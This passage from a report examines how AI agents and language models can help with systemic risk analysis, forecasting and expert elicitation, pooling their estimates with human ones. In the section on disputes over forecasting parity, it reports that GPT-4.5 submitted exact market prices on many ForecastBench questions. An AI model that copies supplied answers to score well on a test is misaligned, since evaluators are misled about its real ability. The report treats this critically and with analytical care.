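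The specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse, and the message might never reach a school or the police. Thinking of this risk requires picturing a particular child talking to a particular toy, but the agents mostly wrote about institutions and markets. Still, several specialists said that starting from the agents' list was easier than from a blank page.

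### Would it work for climate change or disease?

All four cases are uses of AI in people's private lives, but the Futures Wheel isn't limited to such topics. A team could write "a two-week heat wave" or "a new respiratory virus" in the middle of the page. Agents would probably produce a long and varied list there too with little effort, but it is less certain that the list would be good.

The agents produced no environmental risks, which is a warning sign. The topics explain part of this gap, but the specialists pointed out that discarded toys would become electronic waste. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, which had almost the same gap. Fröhling and colleagues suggest asking for each category of risk by name, giving agents different professional roles, and supplying technical documents. An agency working on climate change should do all three and check whether the agents then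 identify environmental risks.

Physical mechanisms also matter more for climate change and disease than for whether griefbots weaken social ties, which is largely a matter of opinion for now. Whether a heat wave shuts down a power plant, for example, depends on the temperature of the cooling water, the plant's operating limits and how long the heat lasts. The agents' one-line risks contained no quantities, delays or thresholds, so raters could judge only whether they sounded plausible. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini apply two established methods for analyzing how the parts of a system interact, and found weaknesses in both models' analyses.

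The human comparison would also be tougher. Fröhling and colleagues recruited people online to work alone, whereas the UK pilot brought specialists together to correct one another. A direct test would run agents on the pilot's three topics and have other experts rate the results alongside the 39 cascades, without knowing which were which. Because the cascades are public, the testers would have to check whether the models had memorized them.

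### When to bring in the AI

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied 54 people who worked in teams across ten in-person workshops. The teams brainstormed the benefits and risks of either a chatbot companion or a system that helps allocate donated kidneys. Half of the teams could use an AI tool, and experts rated the ideas afterward.

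For the chatbot, teams with AI listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. The experts also rated the AI teams' risks as more plausible, with a score of 3.86 compared with 3.56 on a five-point scale. For the kidney system, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, and plausibility was about the same. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. That may be right, but the chatbot comparison had only three teams on each side and the kidney comparison only two, so one unusually good team could have made the difference.

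They also noticed that the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term than those the AI identified, whereas Fröhling and colleagues found the opposite. The difference is probably due to the instructions. Fröhling and colleagues told their agents to look for effects on the whole of society, while Govers and colleagues built their tool around a standard list of AI risks and asked teams for problems that a developer could fix. If so, how systemic the risks a model identifies are depends heavily on what people ask for.

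An early version of the tool made unprompted suggestions every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising." The final version responded only when asked, and at first gave hints rather than complete ideas. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or running out of time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. One participant said nobody on the team had wanted to use it before coming up with their own ideas. The most popular feature sorted similar ideas into groups.

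Some participants worried about anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. One thought the team might have had different ideas without the tool, and another said people became less critical of the tool when time was short. But the experiment did not measure anchoring, because it did not assign some teams to see the AI's ideas first and others to see them last. The advice to start with people's ideas is therefore based on what participants did and preferred.

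Starting with people also makes practical sense because a team can look at the machine's list at any time, but once it has seen the list, it can no longer find out what it would have thought of alone.

### What goes wrong with machine-made lists

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had thirteen experts judge risk analyses that a 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote for products such as hammers and fire extinguishers. In 19 of 24 assessments, the experts rated the list of possible failures good or better for completeness, and some were surprised at how much it covered. But the fire extinguisher list left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that it needs regular outside inspection. Readers can easily miss a gap like this in a long list because the list looks thorough.

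One expert remarked that the text on hammers would make as much sense if it were about steak, cars or airplanes. The model even suggested building eye protection into a hammer. It also confused causes with failures. For example, it treated a slippery grip as a failure, when it is only one reason someone might lose control of the hammer. In a map of how failures cascade, mistakes like this put arrows in the wrong place, which may lead the team to watch or fix the wrong thing.

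Automatic checks can miss repeated risks. Fröhling and colleagues told their model to remove only items with exactly the same meaning, and in one run it cut 27 risks to 25. Their final list of 21 risks for the chatbot companion still includes overburdened health care four times, in slightly different words. A reader who counts items may conclude that this is the main danger, when the model has only repeated the idea.

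A more recent study shows that people still have to sort through what language models suggest. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) examined software that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. Experts had already listed the software's possible failures in two earlier studies. The team then asked four language models for more and received 190 suggestions. It dropped 44 as irrelevant or too vague and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. The experts scored these, and only three passed the threshold for high risk.

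Those three were worth finding because in each one, staff assume that the software or a colleague has done a safety check that nobody has done. Two groups of users in South Africa said that their own procedures made this unlikely, but agreed that people could become complacent. The highest-scoring item resembles one from an earlier list, though Nair and colleagues argue that the cause is different. They did not ask a second group of experts to spend the same time looking for new failures without AI, so people might have found some of the 79 just by looking again.

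### An order of work

Together, these studies support a process in which people list risks first, agents add to the list, and people then check the mechanisms. The health ministry could use this process to study how a failure of hospital records systems might spread.

First, nurses, pharmacists, engineers and emergency planners each write down how they think one failure could lead to others, before anyone sees the AI's list. The ministry then merges their answers into a map and saves a copy.

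Next, agents look for what is missing. The ministry should use several models, since Collier and colleagues found that different models identified different failures. It should give the agents documents about the actual hospitals and ask for neglected categories by name. It should also mark every addition as machine-generated, so that checkers know which items no person has confirmed yet.

Finally, people check the arrows one at a time. They ask what would carry the effect from one box to the next, how long it would take, what might stop it, and whether it has ever happened. Someone can confirm "The outage stops pharmacists from checking prescriptions" with a phone call, but "The outage destroys public trust in medicine" needs several intermediate steps added before anyone can check it. Checking matters most when agents state each consequence as a certainty, as Fröhling and colleagues told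 theirs to do. If each of four links has a 70% chance of holding once the one before it has held, the whole chain has only a 24% chance.

Keeping the two lists separate also makes it possible to estimate roughly how many risks are on neither list. Suppose the staff list 40 risks and the agents 60, with 20 on both lists. The staff found a third of the agents' risks. If they also found a third of all the risks there are, the total is about 120. The two lists together contain 80, so about 40 are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

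The real number is probably higher. The method assumes the two lists are independent, but people and language models both tend to think of the obvious risks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the staff had seen the agents' list before writing their own, the overlap would be almost useless for estimating the total.

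## Estimating probabilities

Once the ministry has mapped how one failure could lead to others, it needs a probability for each link. Many of these links start out as worries, such as "a computer failure could cripple our hospitals." Nobody could check a probability for this, because people would disagree about what counts as crippling.

### From a worry to a question

To score a forecast, people have to know exactly what event it is about, when the deadline is and which source will settle the answer. The ministry could rewrite its worry like this:

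> In 2027, will at least 20 of the ministry's 400 hospitals lose access to their electronic records for more than 24 hours, in outages that begin within 48 hours of one another, according to the ministry's incident register on January 31, 2028?

The 48-hour limit distinguishes one spreading failure from 20 unrelated ones. Naming the register settles who decides, and checking it a month after the deadline allows time for late reports. The ministry would still need rules for unclear cases, such as planned maintenance or a hospital whose staff can read records but not change them.

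A precisely worded question can exclude outcomes that matter. If 15 of the largest hospitals lost their records for a week, the answer would be "no," even though the ministry's fear had come true. The ministry should therefore ask the question with several thresholds, which would also give it several points on a risk curve.

The data needed to settle a forecasting question must also exist. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It estimated a 7% chance for the US. Its answer included the caveat that the US does not routinely count colds, so even in 2040 nobody may know whether the rate has halved. The same blog's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* recommends asking whether NASA's temperature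 data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record, rather than whether 2027 will be "especially hot."

AI can draft such questions, but people should check them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) describes trial runs in which AI relied on nonexistent data, wrote ambiguous rules for settling the answer and missed the political context. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the limits of AI because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, people whose forecasts of world events have been among the most accurate in scored tournaments. Newer models probably write better questions, but they still need to be given information such as how reliably hospitals fill in the ministry's register.

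### How people and AI systems answer

A skilled human forecaster would start with the base rate. Suppose the ministry's hospitals have had two outages this large in 25 years, which gives 8% a year. The forecaster would then look for evidence that 2027 will be different. More hospitals now share one software supplier, which might raise the estimate to 13%. The supplier has also begun testing updates on a few machines before sending them to everyone, which might bring it back down to 10%.

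AI forecasters go through similar steps. Most are general-purpose language models inside a "scaffold," a program that leads the model through the research. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes the instructions for its own fairly simple bots. The model receives the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes." Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

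The best systems do more research. The British startup Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. Combining several forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel out.

AI's main advantage here is the amount of research it can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says an AI system can do a week's worth of a person's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. The article also says that AI systems cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability, and can be too confident in their reasoning.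 People also make the last two mistakes.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, runs a test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions are "dataset questions," which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions," which come from public sites where people bet on events or forecast them. All the questions have yes-or-no answers. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty and converts them to a Brier Index:

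Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these gaps is large enough to rule out equal accuracy, but this does not prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

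In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place. According to the Hindustan Times, one man in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. Its scoring also rewards being close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably favors software that can update every forecast every day.

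Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as the ten best bots. The spring 2026 round had 99 shared questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest round on December 1. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

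| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is so small that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, and the bots seem to be on or ahead of that schedule.

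### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the ForecastBench comparison uses old human scores and the wrong kind of questions, and that the AI systems may be copying.

The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the institute has compared successively newer AI systems with them since. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, with many questions and little time. Good Judgment normally has at least 16 of them work on a question, discuss it and update their forecasts as news arrives. It bases its case for teamwork on randomized experiments in which teams forecast better than individuals.

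Part of this objection does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, because its Pros forecast at the same time as the bots. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros were winning by a large margin, but the spring and summer results have since made that finding out of date. Nobody has yet run a new public test against superforecasters working as a full team. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December. Good Judgment argues that a round with the same design would only replace an old baseline with a newer one. It wants forecasters to be able to update their forecasts and decision-makers to choose the questions.

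The choice of questions matters because AI has an advantage where there are long records to analyze. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment, since many concern one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients ask about new situations with little data, and often want a range of outcomes rather than a yes or no. Good Judgment says AI has not matched superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no figures and admits the sample is small.

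Metaculus also uses numerical and multiple-choice questions. In the spring, the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the other types, though there were too few questions of each type to conclude much from this. Some of the Metaculus Cup's questions were close to what a health ministry might ask, including whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would affect at least five people who had not been passengers. So the objection is weaker for the Metaculus Cup than for ForecastBench, but most of the evidence from both comes from questions that resolve within months.

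The complaint that systems copy market prices is the easiest to test. For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar corresponds to a probability of about 36%, so a system can get a decent score by submitting the market price as its forecast. The institute itself found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact market price for 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994.

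*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who always copied the supplied price would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher. Copying the newer price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored about 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Copying could therefore explain most entries' scores, but not Cassi's. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right."

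Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date, which was slightly more accurate than the price the forecasters had seen. The market did significantly better than 442 of them. After a correction for running so many tests, no entry did significantly better than the market. Without the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) clearly beat it. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair to use for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

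This matters to risk analysts because risks such as hospital outages have no betting markets. The institute's own simple baseline models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The best systems have tools and scaffolding that these models lacked, and would probably do much better. Still, an agency should find out how a system performs without a crowd forecast. The Metaculus results are better evidence on this because the bots had no access to the Pros' forecasts, though they may have found betting prices for similar events online.

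Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on decisions about US interest rates. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had at one point been below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. But under the Brier score, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the average score only if such forecasts are right more than 96% of the time, and one correct forecast isn't enough to show that they are.

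Some AI companies seem able to beat markets. FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, when its system disagrees with the price, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. People hear more about winning bets than losing ones, so these cases probably overstate how well such systems do. But a system that only copied market prices would have given no reason to make these bets.

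On public, well-defined questions with answers within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. This makes it practical for the ministry to forecast every arrow on its map and update the forecasts every week.

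### Long-range, conditional and causal questions

Many questions that matter for systemic risk are harder to score. Some concern the distant future. Others are conditional, such as "If the ministry moves all its hospitals to one supplier, how likely is a large outage?" Others are causal, such as whether the change of supplier would itself make an outage more likely.

Forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they look. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at questions that take years to settle. Capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this. Researchers can instead give a model only the information available at some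 past date and ask it to predict what happened next, but the model's training data may have included the answer.

Conditional questions can take just as long, and often they are never resolved because the condition isn't met. According to a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. Cassi disagrees and is confident in its conditional forecasts, which it already sells to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Those sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

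Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what to do. Suppose 200 hospitals are deciding whether to buy a backup system, and those with old equipment are more likely to buy one. With invented numbers, the share of hospitals that have an outage might look like this:

| | With backup | Without backup |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 20% of 80 hospitals | 30% of 20 hospitals |
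| New equipment | 5% of 20 hospitals | 10% of 80 hospitals |
| All hospitals | 17% | 14% |

A forecaster who knows only whether a hospital has a backup should assign a higher probability of an outage to hospitals with one (17%) than to those without (14%). Yet a backup reduces the risk for hospitals with older equipment and for those with newer equipment. If all 200 hospitals bought one, 12.5% would have an outage, compared with 20% if none did. The ministry needs this last comparison, and making it requires accounting for the age of the equipment.

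AI may help here because it can make so many forecasts. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the equipment is old, give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast one by one. At least one company already tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The method also misses any factor nobody thought to include.

Researchers at the institute are testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to see what the decision causes. These tests could show how much worse AI is at causal questions than at ordinary ones, but not how well it would forecast real hospital outages.

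### Risks without a usable record

Some arrows on the map have no past cases to count. The usual alternative is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The nuclear power industry has long used it for accidents too rare to measure.

In the Delphi method, a common form of elicitation, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend a variant called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate." For the ministry it could work like this:

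1. Each expert privately estimates the chance that a faulty update would reach 20 hospitals before anyone stopped it. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. An answer might be 2%, 20%, 8% and 80%.
2. The experts compare their estimates and reasons in a discussion with a facilitator. One may know about a safeguard that the others had never heard of, or two may have understood the question differently.
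3. Each expert privately gives a final estimate, and the organizers combine them.

Having experts estimate a probability alone before they discuss it keeps a senior or talkative expert from setting the number for everyone, and having them estimate alone again afterward lets them change their minds privately. But agreement after the discussion could also mean that the experts gave in to one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts, and it lists the validation of risk models as an open problem.

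The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the few large tests of such judgments. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants went through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

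By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. Overall, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. So subject knowledge and forecasting skill seem to help accuracy about equally, at least over three years.

Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than expected on three standard tests, and that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. This matters for assessing cyber attacks, because the danger depends partly on what attackers' AI will be able to do.

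These results are weak evidence of who is right over longer periods. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The more worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group has a record of past cases to rely on, and a few years without a catastrophe would fit both estimates. The participants therefore looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The ministry could do the same when its experts disagree about a rare outage, for example by asking how many hospitals will install the next faulty update before the supplier withdraws it.

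### Language models as simulated experts

Expert elicitation is slow. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tested whether language models could take the experts' place. They studied how much AI would help a moderately skilled criminal group attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They estimated the expected damage per year by multiplying four things:

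number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success was itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into the company's network. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult cybersecurity tasks. One model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Of the 43 experts the researchers approached, nine took part, in two rounds with an online discussion in between.

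To simulate experts, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert broke the cybersecurity task into steps, judged how hard each one was, made a first estimate, considered what its range of uncertainty implied and then gave a final estimate. A second round made little difference, so the researchers used only one round.

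The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If two groups agree on the chance of success but one group's estimates of the other three factors are half as large, its expected damage is an eighth as large. In some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

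The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones. All five were the same model given different introductions, so the smaller variation may not reflect real agreement. An agency that treated them as five independent opinions would be too confident in the result. The human experts' estimates of total risk also gave more weight to very large losses.

They were also less consistent than the human experts. The widths of their uncertainty ranges varied more erratically, and they sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, even though the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have given too much weight to how relevant each task was to the attack. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for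 every level of AI capability.

The 6% figure comes from comparing the simulated experts only with other people's guesses. It doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the true values. Both groups also received the same starting values, which would have made their answers more similar even if neither group knew much. A language model learns partly from what experts write, so it may share their mistakes. In the persuasion tournament, a simulated expert that perfectly imitated the specialists would have underestimated AI progress just as they did.

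For the same reason, the disagreement over quantities does not show that the simulated experts were wrong. Murray and colleagues suspect that the model underestimated the total risk, but the human experts may have overestimated it. For now, the researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

An agency can still use simulated experts to produce first estimates for hundreds of factors, then spend its human experts' time on the few that change the total most. It should also ask both groups some questions that will have answers within a year, such as how many hospitals will report ransomware attacks, and score their predictions against what happens.

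## Combining human and machine estimates

The ministry may now have two probabilities for the same arrow on its map, one from its analysts and one from an AI system. Even if the analysts have the better record, combining the two probabilities can improve on the analysts' estimate, as long as the AI tends to make different mistakes.

### How a worse forecast can help

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when this happens under the Brier score. Let g be the human forecast, f the AI forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). Then d = f − g is the disagreement between the two, and e = g − y is the human error. A pooled forecast moves from the human number part of the way toward the AI's:

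pool = g + w × d

A weight w of 0 keeps the human forecast, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the AI's. The pool's error on each question is e + wd, so its Brier score is

E[e²] + 2w × E[de] + w² × E[d²]

where E means the average over all questions. Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point gives the best weight and the resulting improvement in the Brier score:

best weight = −E[de] / E[d²]

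gain = (E[de])² / E[d²]

The AI's accuracy affects these formulas only through d. The AI helps if its estimate tends to be below the human estimate when that estimate is too high and above it when it is too low, which makes E[de] negative. If the AI's disagreements are unrelated to the human errors, its best weight is zero.

Here is an example with five invented questions:

| Human (g) | AI (f) | Outcome (y) | d | e | d × e | d² |
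|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| | | | | **Average** | **−0.024** | **0.086** |

The human forecasts have a Brier score of 0.118, and the AI's forecasts have a worse score of 0.156. The best weight on the AI is 0.024 / 0.086 ≈ 0.28, which gives the combined forecasts a score of 0.111, better than either alone. Most of the benefit comes from the third question, where including the AI's lower forecast reduces an overconfident human estimate.

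Because the curve is symmetrical, any weight between zero and twice the best weight beats the human forecasts alone. Here the upper limit is 0.56, so a plain average, with a weight of 0.5, helps only slightly and scores 0.1155. A weight of 0.6 would do worse than the human forecasts alone.

The weight of 0.28 was fitted to the same five outcomes it was scored on, so it has to be tested on new ones. A simple check is to leave out one question at a time, fit the weight to the other four and forecast the missing one. The weight then ranges from −0.18 to 0.74 and the pool scores 0.188, worse than the AI alone, so five questions are far too few to set a weight.

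### What happened on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 questions that already had an outside forecast. Most of these forecasts came from prediction markets and forecasting crowds, and 520 came from statistical models. Four language models made their own forecasts without seeing the outside ones. The researchers then went through the questions in date order, setting the weights for each question using only outcomes known by then.

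The best single model's Brier score was 24.94% worse than that of the outside forecasts, but the pool's score was 3.35% better (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The researchers had already corrected the outside forecasts for any tendency to be too high or too low, so the gain did not come merely from correcting that tendency.

The models helped most where few people had contributed to the outside forecast. The average weight on the models was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A ministry with a handful of analysts and no betting market is probably closer to the first group, although the study included no such ministry.

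Tiwari and colleagues also tried showing the models the outside forecast first. The models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the value they added to the pool fell by 53%. Their forecasts had moved closer to the outside forecast, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.60 to 0.84. An agency that checked only the models' accuracy would have thought this was an improvement.

These models were small by current standards and could not search for news. They also made their forecasts after the events, although the researchers chose questions dated at least a month after each model's training data ended. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was about as large but could have been due to chance. A stronger model with search would probably deserve more weight, but it may also duplicate more of what people know. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues,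 2026) cites evidence that more accurate AI forecasts correlate more with those of human crowds.

### A rule for yes-or-no judgments

Weights need a record of past outcomes, which an agency may not have. For yes-or-no judgments there is a simpler method. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe the following rule:

1. A person and a machine each answer separately.
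2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

At least one person therefore approves every final answer. If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the final answer is right is

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where the second person sides with a correct first person, and where the second person sides with a correct machine. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine is right 75% of the time, the tree is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The tree would need an average of 1.4 people per case, while the vote would need 2.4, even if it used the third person only when the first two disagreed.

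Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing data on six tasks, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts. On 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, it was about 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and used 28% fewer human judgments. On 422 ForecastBench questions, it was about 4.5 points more accurate. The people in both sets were volunteers recruited online rather than skilled forecasters, and the machine estimates for ForecastBench came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

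But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six tasks. Berger and colleagues recommend the tree mainly for decisions where law, ethics or public trust requires a person to approve the result. For those decisions, the tree is a cheaper and more accurate way to involve people than a vote.

The rule also needs adapting for rare events. Berger and colleagues used a 50% cutoff to turn human forecasts into yes-or-no answers. Almost every forecast of a major outage is below 50%, so the person and the machine would nearly always agree on "no." The ministry should instead ask whether a hospital's risk is high enough to justify an inspection. It can also lower the probability at which the machine answers "yes." If that probability is low enough, the machine will flag every hospital, and a hospital will be cleared only if two people separately answer "no."

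### When adding people lowered accuracy

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found that people made the AI's predictions worse. They asked people and language models to predict which of 30 US technology ventures raising money on Kickstarter would raise the most. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and the researchers registered the predictions before the results were known.

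Each model made 870 comparisons, pairing every venture with every other one in both orders. The same comparisons were divided among 346 managers, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 ventures on paper, on camera and without AI. The researchers measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Who made the ranking | Rank correlation with money raised |
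|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Least accurate investor | 0.04 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Two strongest models combined | 0.77 |

Adding the best investor's estimates to the best model's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap," in which people who review a much better machine's work mostly add noise. Adding a second strong model raised the correlation slightly, but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

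This result is compatible with that of Tiwari and colleagues, mainly because the two studies set the weights differently. Csaszar and colleagues gave both sources equal weight. Under the Brier score, equal weighting improves on the better source only if the best weight on the worse one is more than 0.25. The mathematics of rank correlation is different, but similarly, a source that deserves 10% of the weight can make the combined estimate worse if it gets 50%. The average weights of 0.03 to 0.20 in Tiwari and colleagues' study suggest that equal weighting would probably have made the estimates worse there too. Nobody has reported whether a small, fitted weight on the investors would have helped.

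The people in the venture study also had no information that the models lacked. They could not phone the founders or try the product. Market traders and forecasting crowds can follow the news, while the models in Tiwari and colleagues' study could not. This difference probably helps explain why the AI was the weaker source in that study.

The case against people is also weaker than the table suggests. Csaszar and colleagues identified the best of about 20 models after seeing the results, whereas an agency has to choose one beforehand. Several models that did well on other tests, including Anthropic's, were among the less accurate here. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again among the strongest models on a second set of 26 ventures, which is somewhat reassuring, but that test did not include people. Thirty ventures are too few to be sure that the gap between 0.74 and 0.67 is real.

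Accuracy also depended on the measure. The five ventures that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. The managers were poor at ordering mediocre ventures but good at finding the big successes. A ministry that can inspect only ten hospitals should care more about finding the few worst ones than about ranking them all correctly, so it should score its sources on how well they identify the worst hospitals.

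### When both sources make the same mistakes

Pooling cannot cancel errors that both sources share. In the five-question example, the correlation between the human and AI errors is 0.69. (This is measured around zero error rather than around each source's average error.) Keeping the Brier scores at 0.118 and 0.156 and changing only the correlation gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Brier score of the pool |
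|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.100 |
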